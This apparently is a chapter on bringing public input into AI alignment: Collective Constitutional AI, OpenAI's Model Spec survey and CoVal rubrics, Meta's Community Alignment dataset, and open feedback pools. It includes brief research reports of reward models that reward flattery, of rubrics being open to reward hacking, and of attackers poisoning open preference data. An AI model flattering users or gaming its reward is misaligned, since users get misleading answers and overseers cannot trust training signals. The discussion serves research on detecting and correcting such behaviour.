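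In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced that list with one from the public. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted more spam. The filter excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, though chatbots may affect them too.

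Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers began with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and asked people to vote on at least 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then kept about a quarter of the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

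To choose among these 275, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement $s$ then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement $s$. Multiplying the probabilities gives the smaller group as much power as the larger one. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement. It scores 0.70, although about 89% of all participants support it. A second statement, with 86% support in both groups, scores 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, so the second statement would have been included and the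 first would not, despite its higher overall support.

The researchers set that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two lists to be comparable and their training method to work without changes. A longer or shorter list would have reflected the vote just as accurately.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula partly protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but not one scattered across both groups. For example, a statement still passes if the 14% of each group who oppose it all have the same illness.

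The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new form is weaker than a rule against lying, because it requires choosing one of two responses even if both contain lies. All the principles also counted equally, although people surely care more about not endorsing torture than about choosing the "least scary" response, another principle on the list. Nobody asked participants what should happen when two principles conflict.

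### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the public's rules replaced only part of the preference data.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

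| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by hired raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by hired raters | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use the same kind of scale as Chatbot Arena. The difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The 22-point difference in harmlessness is barely significant and means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which fits the rules people chose. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much of any small difference would appear again if the models were retrained.

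The two models handled disputed subjects differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model declined political opinion questions more often, so its answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. This fits the rules it was trained on, which came from a representative sample of people who had voted for an impartial AI, not for one that shared their opinions.

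These examples suggest that the constitution had an effect, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how well the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained with the method.

The instructions told participants that the rules they voted on would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". However, the model trained on the public's rules was a research model, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. Anthropic decided which of the public's suggestions to accept for Claude. In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

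### Comparing people's judgements with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI began with rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave, including which instructions they should follow when some conflict. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

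Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people disagree about the right response, such as politics or sexual content. For each request, they ranked four answers, three written to reflect different opinions about the ideal response and one by GPT-4o. They also explained their rankings and rated possible criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to its GPT-5 Thinking model and had it rank the same answers according to the rules. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

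The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match people's views. As OpenAI acknowledges, it had already trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, which probably affects how it applies the rules. Where the rules are vague, the ranker may favor answers that people tend to like. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that the rules match people's views.

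The company looked for changes to the rules in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model searched for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the AI to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if many more people took the survey.

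### The changes OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI's reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

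OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that went further. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for overruling participants on tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who accepts a single tailored leaflet may object to a campaign that sends out ten million. But the company could have described that risk and asked the same people again. It also did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views.

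OpenAI says that during the review it was also less likely to adopt a change to a rule that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public had the best chance of changing defaults that users can already override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote, though the company says that it has made many changes in response to their comments.

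Even an accepted change appears in the Model Spec before it affects the model. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, and training may lag behind it.

### Why ordinary preference data misses some preferences

Meta's researchers studied an earlier step, the choice of answers that people compare. Developers who collect preference labels usually have a model write several answers to the same prompt independently. If these answers all share the same outlook, the votes can't show that some people wanted a different one.

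This follows from how reward models learn, which is from the gap between two answers' scores. In the notation of the median method, with $w_{ij}$ as rater $i$'s weight on feature $\phi_j$, that gap is:

$$r_i(x,A) - r_i(x,B) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(\phi_j(x,A) - \phi_j(x,B)\big)$$

A grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith. If both answers on offer are secular, the weight the person gives to religious content can't affect which one they choose. Their choice depends on other features, so the reward model learns nothing from it about faith.

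*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) tested how often this happens. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had selected answers that differed on two scales political scientists use to compare values around the world. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change ("traditional" to "secular-rational"), and the other from physical and economic security to personal autonomy ("survival" to "self-expression").

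People in every country differed widely, but when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers estimated that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. On these everyday requests, differences within countries mattered much more than differences between them, so a separate model for each country would not solve the problem.

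The models can write in other ways but rarely do so unprompted. When each model wrote four answers independently, a traditional answer appeared in 15% of the sets on average and a survival-oriented one in 30%. Asking each model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

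To see whether this helps training, they used a model as a stand-in for a person who always prefers one kind of value. It labelled three sets of answers to the same prompts: independent answers from one model, independent answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one model. They trained Llama models on the labels. The table shows how often the stand-in preferred the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to the original model's answers. A rate of 50% means no change.

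| Value the stand-in preferred | Independent answers, from one model or 21 | Deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51–52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50–53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59–62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58–60% | 85% |

Using more models hardly helped, because they all leaned the same way. The result is strong evidence that ordinary data is weak, since the stand-in did not hide its preference and training still mostly missed it. It is weaker evidence that varied answers would capture real people's preferences, which are less consistent and cover much more than two kinds of values.

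### Recruiting people in five countries

Meta then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They first judged answers to prepared prompts, then wrote their own prompts about something important to them, such as work, religion or politics. Their instructions were to follow only their personal opinion and ignore what the company might value, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to apply OpenAI's priorities.

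Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether opinion on those prompts is divided. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

Meta wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but it struggled to find them. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Even people judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese had to know some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, about 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning.

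Zhang and colleagues ran a second round to recruit missing groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. They also removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks, some of whom they suspected of writing their explanations with AI.

Annotators chose between answers written by Meta's Llama model, so the range of "diverse values" in each set depended on what Llama generated. Annotators could not vote for a view that was missing from the set. Llama also drafted the prepared prompts, under instructions to avoid subjects such as politics, health and human rights, so the prompts that ten or more people judged leave out some of the questions on which public opinion matters most. Meta released the whole dataset for anyone to use but did not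 promise to train its own products on it.

### How written criteria change the weight of a rating

With both constitutions and the Model Spec, people's judgements affect the model's reward through written criteria. Developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a given prompt, which an AI grader applies during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *OpenRubrics* that a single score or a choice between two answers can't capture the several qualities people want in an answer. A rubric lists those qualities separately, so a developer can strengthen one and drop another.

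*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write rubrics that led an AI grader to make the same choices as an existing reward model. The rubrics gave a readable description of what the reward model had learned, which makes it easier to correct for flattery. OpenAI did this for two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies.

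The rubric for ordinary users rewarded accepting the user's premise, affirming their feelings and sounding confident. It also gave high marks to a concrete result, even if it had "minor inaccuracies". The experts' rubric put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly, and penalised invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the contrast. The grader also agreed with the ordinary users' reward model only about 76% of the time. Still, the mild sycophancy in the first rubric is to be expected from the research on user ratings, and OpenAI could have seen it before training a chatbot on that reward.

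A person who adds one scoring criterion can reverse the result of training without any change in users' ratings. In the invented business plan example from the discussion of GPT-4o, approval was weighted at 0.5. The flattering answer scored 1.05 and the honest one 1.00, and flattery made up 62% of the answers after training. If a new criterion deducts 0.1 from any answer that praises a weak plan, the flattering answer's score drops to 0.95 and its share to 38%.

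That person could use the same power for other purposes, as xAI's instructions to its raters on "woke ideology" suggest. An employee can change the grade of every answer by editing one line of the written criteria, while a user who wants to change the outcome needs many others to rate the same way. But outsiders can read the criteria if the company publishes them, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles far more easily than thousands of choices by hired raters.

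But readers also need to know how the grader interprets the list. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which graders could apply in quite different ways. A grader trained on human preferences may also pick up some of people's bias towards flattery. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with rubrics brings consistent gains, but that fixed rubrics are vulnerable to reward hacking. OpenAI's study did not test whether editing a rubric and training on it would remove the unwanted behaviour without causing new problems.

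### Letting the public write the criteria

The public, rather than the company, could write the criteria. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI turned criteria from its 2025 survey into rubrics. For each prompt, participants had rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add and rate their own. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after cleaning.

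The full version keeps them all, including those that contradict each other. An answer's score, before adjusting for the highest possible total, is the sum over the criteria it meets of

$$\bar{m}\; n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average rating of the criterion and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root keeps popular criteria from dominating. It also gives individuals surprising weight, because only its author rated each added criterion. A criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 contributes 10 points. A prepared criterion that 16 people rated +5 on average contributes $5 \times 2$, also 10 points.

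A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Participants disagreed about whether the AI should take a side when asked if a universal basic income would help the American economy. The shorter version keeps the request for thorough arguments for and against but omits the request for a clear position. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

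They tested the rubrics on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, and the short version of the rubrics did as well as the full one. Rubrics like these therefore predict a crowd's judgement fairly well, but an individual's only slightly better than chance. OpenAI presents them as a way to examine models and has not said that it trains on them.

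### An open pool of feedback

In all these projects, a company decided when to ask and what to do with the replies. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more independent arrangement, in which people's feedback goes into a shared pool that anyone can use instead of staying with the large providers. The proposal draws on open-source software, citizen science and projects such as Wikipedia, where volunteers maintain something everyone can use.

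The plan centres on specialised models for particular communities. Nurses, for example, might use a model for medical notes and correct its mistakes. Their corrections would improve that model, giving them a reason to keep contributing, and would also go into the general pool. This could give people more control than any of the company surveys, because a community that runs its own model can decide how much each kind of feedback counts and whether to release the next version. The general pool would not offer that control, since each developer using it could still choose how to weight the feedback.

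Mutual benefit may persuade people to contribute, but someone still has to pay for servers, moderation and the models. Paying contributors would cost much more. If each comparison in Community Alignment took three minutes, which is only a guess, its annotators would have earned between $330,000 and $1 million in total. Companies and governments could afford that, but a funder may want to influence what the pool collects. Volunteers are cheaper, but they may be as unrepresentative as Chatbot Arena's visitors.

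Privacy is harder to protect in an open pool than in a company's database, because the pool's managers can't delete copies that others have downloaded. Even with names removed, messages that mention someone's job, town and illness could identify them. ShareLM, a browser extension from some of the same researchers, lets people contribute their chats and ratings and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. This only helps if they remember what they wrote and recognise what it reveals.

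Protecting privacy also makes poisoning harder to stop. To limit how much one person contributes, or to spot an account that lies about a single subject, the pool's managers have to link each person's ratings, which makes people easier to identify. An attacker could also download the pool to see which false ratings got past the filters, and many developers might train on those ratings. But outside researchers could search an open pool for suspicious patterns, which they can't do with the ratings that OpenAI or Meta keeps. One compromise would be to publish the ratings openly but let only approved researchers see which ones came from the same person.

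By 2026 much more feedback was publicly available than when the proposal appeared. Meta had released Community Alignment, OpenAI had released the data from its survey, and Huang and colleagues had shared their participants' statements and votes. But in each case a company designed the collection and then stopped collecting, and feedback becomes outdated as models change. Zhang and colleagues call continuous collection from users a promising next step. Chatbot Arena collects feedback continuously, but its operator no longer promises to publish all of it.
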